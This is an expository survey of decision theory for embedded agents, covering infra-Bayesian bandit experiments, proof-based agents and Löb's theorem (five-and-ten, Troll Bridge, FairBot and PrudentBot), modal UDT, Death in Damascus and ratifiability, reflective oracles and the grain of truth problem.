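In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues reported what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, meaning one that learns by trial and error from rewards. Most of their tests use a two-armed bandit, a machine with two levers that pay out at unknown rates. As a check, they gave the agent a single distribution in four such problems, and its choices exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

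In the next test, an unknown mechanism reset each arm's chance of a payout before every pull, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. On average, it could earn at most 0.3 less per pull than the better arm would have paid, while an agent that always pulled the first arm could earn 0.5 less. But the Bayesian agents in this comparison had priors concentrated on a single extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

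For Newcomb's problem, they put $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque one, and varied the predictor's accuracy from 50% to 100%. The agent took only the opaque box when the accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below, which is optimal. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and its model specified how the prediction depended on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. It also had no need for the infinite reward, and an EDT agent would have made the same choices. The test shows that the program can evaluate policies when it is told how the predictor responds to them. Kosoy's claim that an agent could learn this from experience remains untested.

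The last test was a bandit with a trap. One arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in risky worlds the better arm sometimes made the agent lose 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had a prior over which arm was better, and Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents had a prior over both. Some were greedy, always taking the act with the highest expected value. The others used Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true world.

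| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
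| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than Bayesians that were nearly sure the world was safe. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 39.6, which was 99 times that of the greedy Bayesian. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to its regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 means that it pulled that arm 99 times.

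These results concern bad priors, which is a different problem from the one that motivated infra-Bayesianism. Every agent had the true world among its hypotheses, though the Bayesian agents that did badly gave it a low probability. The problems also had no changing states, so the agents never had to plan more than one step ahead. Aryal and colleagues say that their program cannot yet handle larger sets of hypotheses and that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of pulls.

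### Is the worst case too cautious?

Kosoy's agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, and averages across hypotheses using her prior. This is Kosoy's reply to the worry that a person who always prepared for the worst might never leave the house. Suppose the agent can spend the day working, which is worth 10 if the day is normal and 0 if a meteor destroys the earth that night, or saying goodbye to her family, which is worth 1 in either case. If a single hypothesis covers both possibilities, working has a worst case of 0, so she says goodbye. If the normal day is one hypothesis with a weight of 95% and the meteor is another with 5%, working is worth 9.5 and saying goodbye is worth 1, so she works. A hypothesis on which she is doomed whatever she does does not affect her choice, because it adds the same amount to the value of every policy.

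Much therefore depends on which uncertainty the agent puts inside a hypothesis and which it covers with its prior. In the trap experiment, the designers put the choice between safe and risky worlds inside a hypothesis, and the agent kept avoiding an arm that was usually safe. If they had given it a probability for each kind of world instead, it would have been an ordinary Bayesian. One critic asked what facts about the world determine the right set, since one could always find a set that rationalises a given degree of caution. For a set of ordinary distributions, the answer is that the set is correct if it contains the true distribution. But by that standard the set of all distributions is always correct, even though it is useless for making decisions.

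Newcomb-like problems don't provide evidence for assuming the worst. An agent who assumed the best, and treated a wrong prediction as infinitely bad, would also value one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000. The argument for assuming the worst comes from learning theory. If the agent can learn which of her hypotheses hold, and one of them does, she will eventually get at least the expected utility she calculated for it. An agent who assumed the best would have no such guarantee.

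### Is the infinite reward a cheat?

Another critic complains that the infinite reward adds nothing. The modeller decides that the agent can't contradict the prediction, assigns infinite value to the cases where it does, and then ignores those cases because they are never the worst. Crossing them out would be simpler. In Newcomb's problem, the result is the same as for an EDT agent who assigns zero probability to wrong predictions.

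Kosoy admits that she first introduced the infinite reward as an ad hoc device, but she now derives it from the mathematics. If contradicting the prediction is impossible, the set of distributions for what happens after a contradiction is empty, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention. The zero supracontribution plays the same role in the 2025 version. Deriving the reward this way answers the objection that it is arbitrary, but the modeller still has to stipulate that acts can't contradict predictions. FDT has a similar gap, since someone has to draw the arrow from the agent's decision function to the prediction.

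The transparent boxes show that the infinite reward is not equivalent to deleting cases by hand. If the modeller deleted every case in which the predicted policy differed from the agent's actual policy, the agent would leave the $1,000 behind when she saw a full box, and get the million. The infinite reward rules out a wrong prediction only if the agent might do something that reveals the mistake. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore learn that the predictor is right about what she does, but she has no evidence about whether it is right about what she would do in situations that never arise.

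## Can an agent reason about its own choice by proof?

FDT and infra-Bayesianism both need someone to specify how a prediction depends on what the agent does. A proof-based agent tries to derive this dependence from source code. It knows the program that runs the world, including its own code, and looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I do a, I get u". If this worked, it would supply the logical counterfactuals that FDT needs.

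Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, writes Newcomb's problem as a program U that runs the agent's program A twice. The first run is the prediction. U puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if A() = 1, meaning that the agent takes one box, and leaves it empty if A() = 2, meaning that the agent takes both. The second run is the act itself, and U then returns the agent's winnings. A simple proof-based agent does this:

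1. For each action a, search for a proof of "if A() = a, then U() = u" for some payoff u, and stop at the first one.
2. Do the action with the highest payoff found.

The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since numbers can encode programs and proofs, PA can express statements about what a program returns and about what PA itself proves.

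In Newcomb's problem, U's code alone implies that the agent gets $1,000,000 if A() = 1 and $1,000 if A() = 2. An agent that proves both statements takes one box. Nobody has to specify separately that the prediction depends on the agent's decision function. If the predictor ran a differently written program that PA could prove equivalent to A, the agent could discover that equivalence too.

Reasoning about one's own choice by proof runs into a problem with the word "if", as in Schwarz's objection to FDT. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. So when an agent takes both boxes, "if it takes only one box, it gets Y" is true for any Y.

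### Löb's theorem and the five-and-ten problem

Write □P for "PA proves P". Martin Löb's theorem is that for any sentence P,

if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

As an article in Inference explains, PA can prove □P → P only for those sentences P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because, if PA's axioms are true, everything PA proves is true, so □P → P is true for every P.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the derivation line by line. In outline, suppose PA proves □P → P.

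1. Construct a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to □ψ → P. Gödel's methods for building self-referential sentences make this possible.
2. If PA proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → P. It proves □ψ too, because it can check its own proofs. So it proves P. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □P.
3. Combining this with □P → P gives □ψ → P.
4. But □ψ → P is equivalent to ψ, so PA has now proved ψ, and can therefore prove □ψ.
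5. From □ψ and □ψ → P, it proves P.

Ahrenbach points out that the same steps work for knowledge as well as arithmetic, if an agent can think about self-referential sentences and knows what it knows. The usual logics of knowledge add the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. By Löb's theorem, such an agent would know every sentence, including false ones.

*Embedded Agency* applies the theorem to a very easy choice. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. U returns whatever sum the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof of some statement of the form

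if A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y

and takes the $5 if it finds one in which x is greater than y. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement with x = 5 and y = 0.

1. Suppose PA proves P. If the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. U() is then 5, so the first half of P is true. A() = 10 is false, so the second half is true too.
3. These steps use only the two programs' source code, so PA can carry them out. It proves □P → P.
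4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The mathematics is correct, and P is true. The agent goes wrong by treating P as a reason to leave the $10, even though the second half of P is true only because it leaves the $10. More thinking doesn't help, since a longer search makes the agent more likely to find the proof. A little doubt doesn't help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can construct the same proof for the case it considers 95% likely.

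Spurious proofs can be a problem even for an agent that, unlike this one, does not favour the $5 whenever it finds a suitable proof. An agent that looks for proofs of any kind, shortest first, takes the $10, because it is very easy to prove that taking $10 yields $10. But if someone rewrites U in an equivalent form that is hard to analyse, the shortest proof will be a spurious one that bypasses the complicated code. The agent's choice would then depend on the order in which it searches.

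### Doing whatever one can prove one won't do

Slepnev's repair, which he developed with Vladimir Nesov, adds a step at the start:

1. If the formal system proves A() ≠ a for some action a, do a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that the system proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Do the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". If the system proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, the agent would immediately take it, and the theorem would be false. A sound system proves only truths, so it never proves this about any action.

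This also rules out spurious proofs. PA can prove that taking $10 yields $10. If it could also prove that taking $10 yields nothing, it could prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, which it can't. Each action therefore has only one provable payoff, and the agent takes the $10. The same argument shows that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with an exact copy of itself.

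The repair has three drawbacks. The agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program ever stops, because it has to know whether a proof exists, however long. It also needs a provable payoff for every action. A reader suggested counting an action as worth zero when no payoff is provable, but Slepnev was reluctant to call the result optimal, since such cases often arise in games between players who differ. Finally, the agent can't use its own proof system to prove what it will do. We can prove that it takes one box, but only by assuming that the system is sound, which the system can't prove.

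A later version avoids the chicken rule by considering outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, the agent looks for an action that provably leads to it, and takes the first one it finds. In the five-and-ten problem, it proves that taking $10 yields $10, so it takes the $10. A spurious proof about an action it rejects can't mislead this agent, because it acts only on proofs about the action it takes. If the proof system is sound, the agent gets the outcome it proved.

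### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem that defeats both repairs. An agent can cross a bridge and get 10, or stay and get 0. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, so its proofs are no reason to cross. The agent crosses if it can prove that crossing is worth 10, and otherwise stays. Let Q be "if I cross, I get −10".

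1. Suppose PA proves Q, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. It crosses only if PA also proves that crossing is worth 10. Together with Q, this means that PA proves the agent doesn't cross.
3. But the agent has crossed because of a proof, and PA can confirm this by checking the proof and following the program. PA therefore proves a contradiction, so the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10.
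4. So PA proves □Q → Q. By Löb's theorem it proves Q, and the agent stays.

Staying is understandable, since this agent could never have proved the bridge safe. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. But it is strange that the agent becomes certain the bridge would explode if the agent crossed, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

In a probabilistic version, the agent does make a bad choice. It is certain of everything it can prove, takes any action to which it assigns probability zero, and otherwise maximises expected utility. If the agent crosses because of the probability-zero rule, the troll blows up the bridge. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It then values crossing less than staying, so it would cross only because of the rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that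 crossing leads to an explosion. Because it is certain of this, it stays, and would do so even if an explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit of utility and a safe crossing gained it 10. A learning agent might cross safely for years, then find the proof and stop.

A chess player has to work out where a move leads before she can tell whether playing it would be mad, so she shouldn't reject it on the grounds that she would have to be mad to play it. The same objection applies to some readers' defence of the agent's refusal to cross. They argue that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which it could do only if its logic were broken. The proof-based agent resembles the EDT agent who won't pet the kitten. Both add "I do this" to what they believe and see what follows, including what it would reveal about themselves.

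The argument depends on details of the agent's program, but one can usually adapt the troll to a new program. The chicken rule prevents the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, but a troll that punishes use of the rule makes a new spurious proof possible.

### Why two suspicious programs cooperate

Löb's theorem also has a welcome consequence when two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once and can read each other's source code. Economists had long known of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects against a copy that differs only by a comment. If the two programs instead simulate each other, they never finish.

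*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though it may look as if each would wait for the other, or as if mutual cooperation and mutual defection were equally possible. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

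1. By the definition of FairBot, □A → B and □B → A.
2. If PA proves that both cooperate, it proves A and it proves B, so both do cooperate. That is, □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. PA can prove step 2 from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it proves that both cooperate.
4. Each finds the proof and cooperates.

Slepnev first proved this result. The second FairBot can be in another programming language, and it can even use a somewhat different formal system.

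Barasz and colleagues generalise FairBot with provability logic, which treats □ as a symbol with its own rules of inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the subject grew out of Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem. A modal agent is a program X whose choice against any opponent Z fits a formula

X cooperates with Z ↔ φ(Z cooperates with X, Z cooperates with Y₁, Z cooperates with Y₂, …)

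where Y₁, Y₂ and so on are simpler modal agents, and every statement about Z's choices appears inside a □. X thus acts on what is provable about Z. This restriction guarantees that circular definitions have exactly one solution. For a FairBot playing itself, the definition reduces to p ↔ □p, and the only solution is that p is true. A computer can work out the result of any match between modal agents without searching for proofs.

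FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, though it would do better to defect. Barasz and colleagues think this matters because almost anything can count as a CooperateBot. A cold virus that could make its host much sicker, but doesn't, is "cooperating", and nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates if two conditions hold:

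- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. It needs the extra axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does so only if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't prove that no such proof exists without assuming its own consistency. The second condition has to mention a third party because, as Barasz and colleagues prove, any modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

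No modal agent does at least as well as every other modal agent against every opponent. If two modal agents ever behave differently, a third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

### Programs with finite time

FairBot as defined may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, limits it to proofs of at most k characters. Write □ₙP for "there is a proof of P with at most n characters". Suppose p(k) is a statement about the number k, and f is a computable function that grows fast enough. The bounded theorem is that

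if the system proves that □f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

For a formal system that can check its own proofs efficiently, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. If p(k) is "FairBot with limit k cooperates with itself", the condition holds with f(k) = k, so FairBot cooperates with itself once k is large enough. One general argument covers every large k, and applying it to a particular k takes little more space than writing k down, so the proof fits within the limit. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists this question, and none had answered it correctly with a valid argument.

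Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. It seems more generous than FairBot, but when two of them meet and k is large, both defect. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by the bounded theorem such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions should adopt FairBot's policy before becoming transparent to each other, because a policy of trusting until there is proof of bad faith can itself make that proof possible. They only conjectured what happens when the two kinds of program meet, and weren't sure that every modal agent has a bounded version.

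Critch regards the result as a challenge to CDT, like Newcomb's problem. What one FairBot prints has no effect on the other machine, so by causal reasoning it should print "defect". But no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, so the higher payoff from defecting alone was never available. A causal decision theorist can still say that installing FairBot was wise. FairBot follows a fixed rule and never compares payoffs, so its success doesn't show that an agent choosing for itself would cooperate. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their theorems imply that rational agents will cooperate in such games, and answer "no, not yet".

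### An optimality theorem and its limits

In its standard form, modal UDT checks outcomes from best to worst, looking for an action that provably leads to each one, and takes a default action if nothing is provable. *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to turn an agent with a halting oracle into a formula of provability logic. A decision problem is likewise a set of formulas that determine the outcome from the agent's action.

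Benja Fallenstein proved that modal UDT is optimal in a limited sense. The theorem covers problems that are provably extensional, meaning PA proves that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. This condition is one way to make the idea of a fair problem precise. For every such problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA plus φ, gets the best outcome any agent can get.

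In an extensional problem, each action leads to one outcome, so there is a true table φ of actions and outcomes. Using φ, the agent can prove that some action leads to the best achievable outcome. It could stop earlier only if it proved that another action led to an outcome at least as good. It would then take that action and get that outcome, since everything it proves is true.

Under the theorem, only a lack of mathematical knowledge can make modal UDT fail on an extensional problem. This is informative even though φ may seem to give the agent the answers in advance, because the five-and-ten agent fails despite already being able to prove that $10 is worth $10. The theorem leaves open how the agent would find φ. Later work made φ less specific to each problem, since it is enough to add a sufficiently strong axiom about the consistency of PA.

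No single version of modal UDT is optimal on every extensional problem. For any decision theory T, one can construct an "evil" problem that computes what T does when facing that same problem. An agent that takes the same action as T gets the second-best outcome, and an agent that takes any other action gets the best. The problem is extensional because payoffs depend only on the action, yet T does worse on it than a program that takes some other action without any reasoning.

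Evil problems don't contradict the theorem, because the theorem allows φ to vary with the problem, whereas an evil problem is constructed after T is fixed. An agent with a stronger formal system can prove what T does and choose differently, but it has an evil problem of its own. If its system proved what it would do in that problem, the system would also prove that a different action led to the best outcome. The agent would then take that action, so the system would have proved something false.

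### Which conditionals are the right ones?

Proof gives a precise meaning to the claim that a prediction depends on a choice, at least when the link can be proved from the code, but it doesn't give a general account of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Modal UDT succeeds on extensional problems because it needs only a true conditional about the action it takes. It may be unable to prove anything useful about an action it rejects, and in Troll Bridge it proves something absurd about the rejected action.

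Slepnev distinguishes "serious" conditionals, such as "if I take one box, I get a million", from "silly" ones that are true only because the agent won't do what the first half describes. Neither he nor his readers could define the difference. One reader proposed that a conditional is silly if the easiest way to prove it is to prove that its first half is false. Slepnev replied that one can alter the formal system to make chosen proofs longer, so the verdict would depend on how the system was written. The same reader suggested accepting any conditional that can be proved without looking at the agent's own code. That works when U refers to A by name, but Slepnev answered that in general the agent isn't told where its copies are and has to find them.

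*Embedded Agency* gives a reason why this seems so easy from outside. Whoever poses a decision problem describes a world with a gap in it and considers different agents to fill the gap, which already separates the choice from everything else. An agent inside the world has no such gap, but people still manage to reason about their choices. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may find it bizarre to imagine taking the $5, and think she would have to be blind to do it, but she still sees that she would end up with less money. A formal agent may have an equally bizarre belief about taking the $10 and take the $5 because of it.

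## Can an agent hold probabilities about its own choice?

A proof-based agent has trouble evaluating an action if it can prove that it won't take it. Probabilities seem to avoid this problem, since someone who thinks it 90% likely that she will take the $10 can still ask what would happen if she took the $5. But when her situation includes a prediction of her choice, her probabilities for her own acts affect her probabilities for whatever depends on the prediction. An act may then look better or worse as she becomes more confident that she will choose it.

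### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper discussed the best-known example in 1978, and Levinstein and Soares give it payoffs in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. You are in Damascus, and Death tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. He predicts you perfectly, and yesterday he chose his destination by predicting where you would be. You can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. If you and Death are in different cities tomorrow, you survive, which is worth $1,000 to you.

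Let x be your probability that you will stay. Since Death is never wrong, x is also your probability that he will be in Damascus. Your choice has no effect on where he goes, so CDT values your options at

staying: $1,000 × (1 − x)
fleeing: $1,000 × x − $1

If x is 0.9, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899, so you lean towards fleeing. But as x falls, Aleppo looks more dangerous, and if you became certain that you would flee, staying would be worth $1,000 and fleeing −$1. Newcomb's problem doesn't cause this instability, because a CDT agent values two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing however confident she is about her choice.

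Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, proposed in 1983 that a rational choice should be ratifiable. A decision is ratifiable if, by the probabilities the agent would have after making a final decision but before acting on it, carrying it out is at least as good as doing anything else. In Newcomb's problem, only the decision to take both boxes passes this test, because taking both looks $1,000 better whichever decision the agent has made. The test therefore brings Jeffrey's theory closer to CDT, provided the predictor foresees only decisions. If he also foresees when people fail to carry out their decisions, the act is still evidence about what the box contains, even after the decision.

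Neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable. James Joyce, building on work by Brian Skyrms, argues that you should keep deliberating, because how attractive an act looks is evidence about what you will do. You calculate the value of each act, become a little more confident that you will do what looks better, revise your probability for Death's location, and calculate again. If you make suitably small adjustments, you stop at x = 0.5005, where both options are worth $499.50. Damascus is then just enough more dangerous than Aleppo to offset the $1 fare.

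Causal decision theorists disagree about what you should do at that point. Joyce permits either act, while Frank Arntzenius holds that CDT tells you only what to believe. Levinstein and Soares object that if you flee, you pay a dollar and still die in Aleppo. EDT and FDT agents stay in Damascus and die there without paying the dollar.

The disagreement matters more in Arif Ahmed's variant, where fleeing is free and someone offers to sell you a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether you buy the coin but not how it lands. If you use it to pick your city, you have an even chance of surviving, so buying it is worth $499. If you don't buy it, you are certain to die. But whatever x is, under CDT at least one city is worth $500 or more, so a CDT agent never buys the coin. The buyer in the adversarial offer overvalues one of the two boxes through a similar calculation.

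All this assumes that a deliberating agent has probabilities for her own acts. Savage's theory doesn't include any, and Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that she shouldn't have them. Probabilities are often explained through bets, and someone who bets on her own act can make sure she wins. But if Death is never wrong, an agent who has a probability for his location also has one for her own choice.

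### Does deliberation reconcile EDT with CDT?

Eells thought that self-knowledge makes EDT and CDT agree. Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion by saying that an agent acts on the probabilities she has at the end of deliberation. Neither explained how deliberation leads to this agreement. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, reviews Skyrms's model of deliberation, which seemed to show that deliberation doesn't make the two theories agree, and offers a model in which it does.

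Let d be the difference between the agent's probability that the opaque box is full if she takes one box and her probability that it is full if she takes both. For an EDT agent, one-boxing is better than two-boxing by

$1,000,000 × d − $1,000

so she prefers one box if d is above 0.1%. In Skyrms's model, she becomes more confident that she will do whatever currently has the higher expected utility. He also assumed that d shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either act, since by then she knows her own inclinations. An undecided agent starts with a large d and leans towards one-boxing. As she becomes more certain, d falls to 0.1%, the two acts look equally good, and she stops. She is then nearly sure that she will take one box, but not quite. Only an agent who is already close to certain that she will take both boxes ends up doing so.

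Huttegger objects that the agent has no reason to stop deliberating just because two acts look equally good. If her act is still evidence about what is in the box, she can learn more by thinking about her own motives. He therefore assumes that d shrinks as she deliberates, whichever act she favours. She may lean towards taking one box for a while, but once d drops below 0.1%, she starts to lean towards taking both, and eventually becomes certain that she will. This result doesn't depend on exactly how fast d shrinks.

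Huttegger limits the claim to agents who act "with integrity", meaning that their choices depend only on their probabilities, their utilities and a decision rule they endorse. An agent might reasonably believe that the predictor knows something about how she decides that she can't discover by reflection. In that case, d may never fall far enough for EDT to stop recommending one box. The assumption looks least plausible when the other party is an exact copy, because however well the agent understands her own motives, the copy will do what she does, even if she changes her mind at the last moment.

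Agents who deliberate in this way also collect $1,000, where an ordinary EDT agent usually collects $1,000,000. Huttegger's argument therefore gives a reason to deliberate for so long only to people who think two-boxing is correct and want EDT to recommend it.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

In Death in Damascus, only one party predicts the other. When two agents predict each other, it is unclear whether consistent predictions exist. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if their choices match; otherwise the second wins. Suppose both players are programs that know each other's source code. If each simulates the other, neither ever finishes. If each could somehow foresee the other's definite choice, the loser would choose differently, so the forecast would be wrong. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it can answer questions about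 ordinary programs but not about programs that use the oracle.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the contradiction by letting the oracle answer at random in certain cases. Programs may toss coins and may consult the oracle. A query consists of a program M that always outputs 0 or 1, and a fraction p. It asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p, when M itself can use the same oracle. An oracle is reflective if it follows these rules:

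- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then output the opposite of the oracle's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

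1. If 1 − x were above one half, the oracle would have to answer 1 for certain. Then x would be 1 and 1 − x would be 0, which is a contradiction.
2. If 1 − x were below one half, the oracle would have to answer 0 for certain. Then x would be 0 and 1 − x would be 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So 1 − x is exactly one half. The oracle may then answer at random, and answering 1 half the time gives x = ½, as required.

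The program fails to prove the oracle wrong because the oracle's answers have to be right only about the probability of each output, not about which one will occur.

The proof that one oracle can handle every query at once starts with any table listing the chance of answering 1 to each query. The table determines how every program behaves, and that behaviour determines which answers would have been correct. Most queries have a single correct answer, but for borderline queries any chance from 0 to 1 is acceptable. A reflective oracle is a fixed point, meaning a table whose chances are already acceptable given the behaviour they produce. Because the acceptable chances for each query always form an unbroken range, a standard theorem guarantees that at least one such table exists.

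Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary proof for finite sets of queries, provided the programs consult the oracle only about queries in the set and only a limited number of times. The proof sets up a game with one player for each query. A player who answers 1 receives the probability that the program outputs 1, and a player who answers 0 receives the query's threshold, p. Additional players copy these players' strategies, so that a program can consult the oracle more than once and get independent replies. In a Nash equilibrium, each player answers 1 when the program's probability is above p and 0 when it is below, so the equilibrium strategies form a reflective oracle.

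The connection also runs the other way. Suppose a CDT agent has two possible acts, and the utilities of their results lie between 0 and 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ × (1 + the utility of act 1 − the utility of act 0)

and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. If it does what the oracle answers, it always takes the better act, and the oracle breaks ties. The agent doesn't have to simulate anything, so its environment can contain other agents built in the same way. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for any Nash equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle leads them to play it. Game theorists usually begin with a list of players and let them randomise. Here the other players are ordinary parts of each agent's environment, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

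If Death were a program of this kind and wanted only to find you, Death in Damascus would be Matching Pennies with a $1 fare. In equilibrium, you would stay half the time, Death would come to Damascus with probability 0.5005, and you would survive half the time. The Death that Levinstein and Soares describe is more dangerous because he predicts even the result of a coin toss in your head. Because these programs use CDT, they defect against their own copies.

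### The grain of truth problem

The agents in Matching Pennies know each other's programs, but real players usually have to learn how others behave. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an endlessly repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium if each responds optimally to her beliefs and her prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The theorem is useful only if the strategies that players consider possible include the ones that optimal players would adopt. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies with this property.

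*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and will then defect forever. The best response is a strategy of the same form, so the class contains its own best responses. But if the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response to a mixture of its strategies may lie outside it. Adding that response to the class changes the other player's beliefs and therefore her best response, which may also lie outside the class. Infra-Bayesians respond to this kind of difficulty by giving up the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses.

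Leike and colleagues keep the assumption. Their class consists of every strategy that a program can carry out with the help of one fixed reflective oracle, including every strategy that an ordinary program can follow. A Bayesian mixture of all these strategies also belongs to the class. So does an optimal response to the mixture, because an agent can use the oracle to compare its acts. A player can therefore consider every strategy in the class and still respond optimally with a strategy from the class.

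Leike and colleagues also proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell when a guess has become accurate. The program lists all queries, and at stage k it tries answers to the first k, runs each queried program for k steps, and backtracks if the answers already break the rules. It follows that a reflective oracle can't reveal which programs halt. If it could, a program could use that information to calculate the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite, with no randomness to prevent a contradiction.

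A grain of truth isn't enough when the players don't know the game. A Bayesian who believes an unfamiliar act might ruin her will avoid it, and may never find out that it is harmless. Leike and colleagues therefore had their players use Thompson sampling, which occasionally leads them to act on less likely hypotheses. These players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues corrected and extended this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (August 2025). They say that the 2016 paper had not fully solved the problem as Kalai and Lehrer posed it. They show that ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game converge to an approximate equilibrium without Thompson sampling. With Thompson sampling, players get a similar result in unknown computable extensive-form games. An extensive-form game unfolds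 over time, and players act on what they have observed so far. However, the players must all share the same oracle, so part of their agreement is built in before they meet.

### Agents that predict themselves

Wyeth and colleagues apply the same methods to an agent that predicts its own behaviour. This agent derives from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI has a prior over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones, and plans optimally, but it doesn't try to learn about its own policy. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues described Self-AIXI, which also has a prior over the policies it might be running. At each step it chooses the act that would be best if it then behaved as it predicts it will, so it doesn't have to plan its whole future.

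Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI eventually acts like AIXI if, among other conditions, its predictions of itself become accurate. This requires its real policy to be one of those it considers, which they couldn't guarantee. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct a self-predicting agent that meets this requirement.

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. If it sees itself cooperate, it learns about its own policy but nothing about its copy's. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combine the two. Their agent's hypotheses are whole universes, each of which specifies both what the agent will do and what it will observe. The agent revises its probabilities after each observation and after each of its own acts. In the simplest version, where the universes are deterministic,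 it chooses the act a that maximises

Σ P(λ | h, a) × V(λ, h, a)

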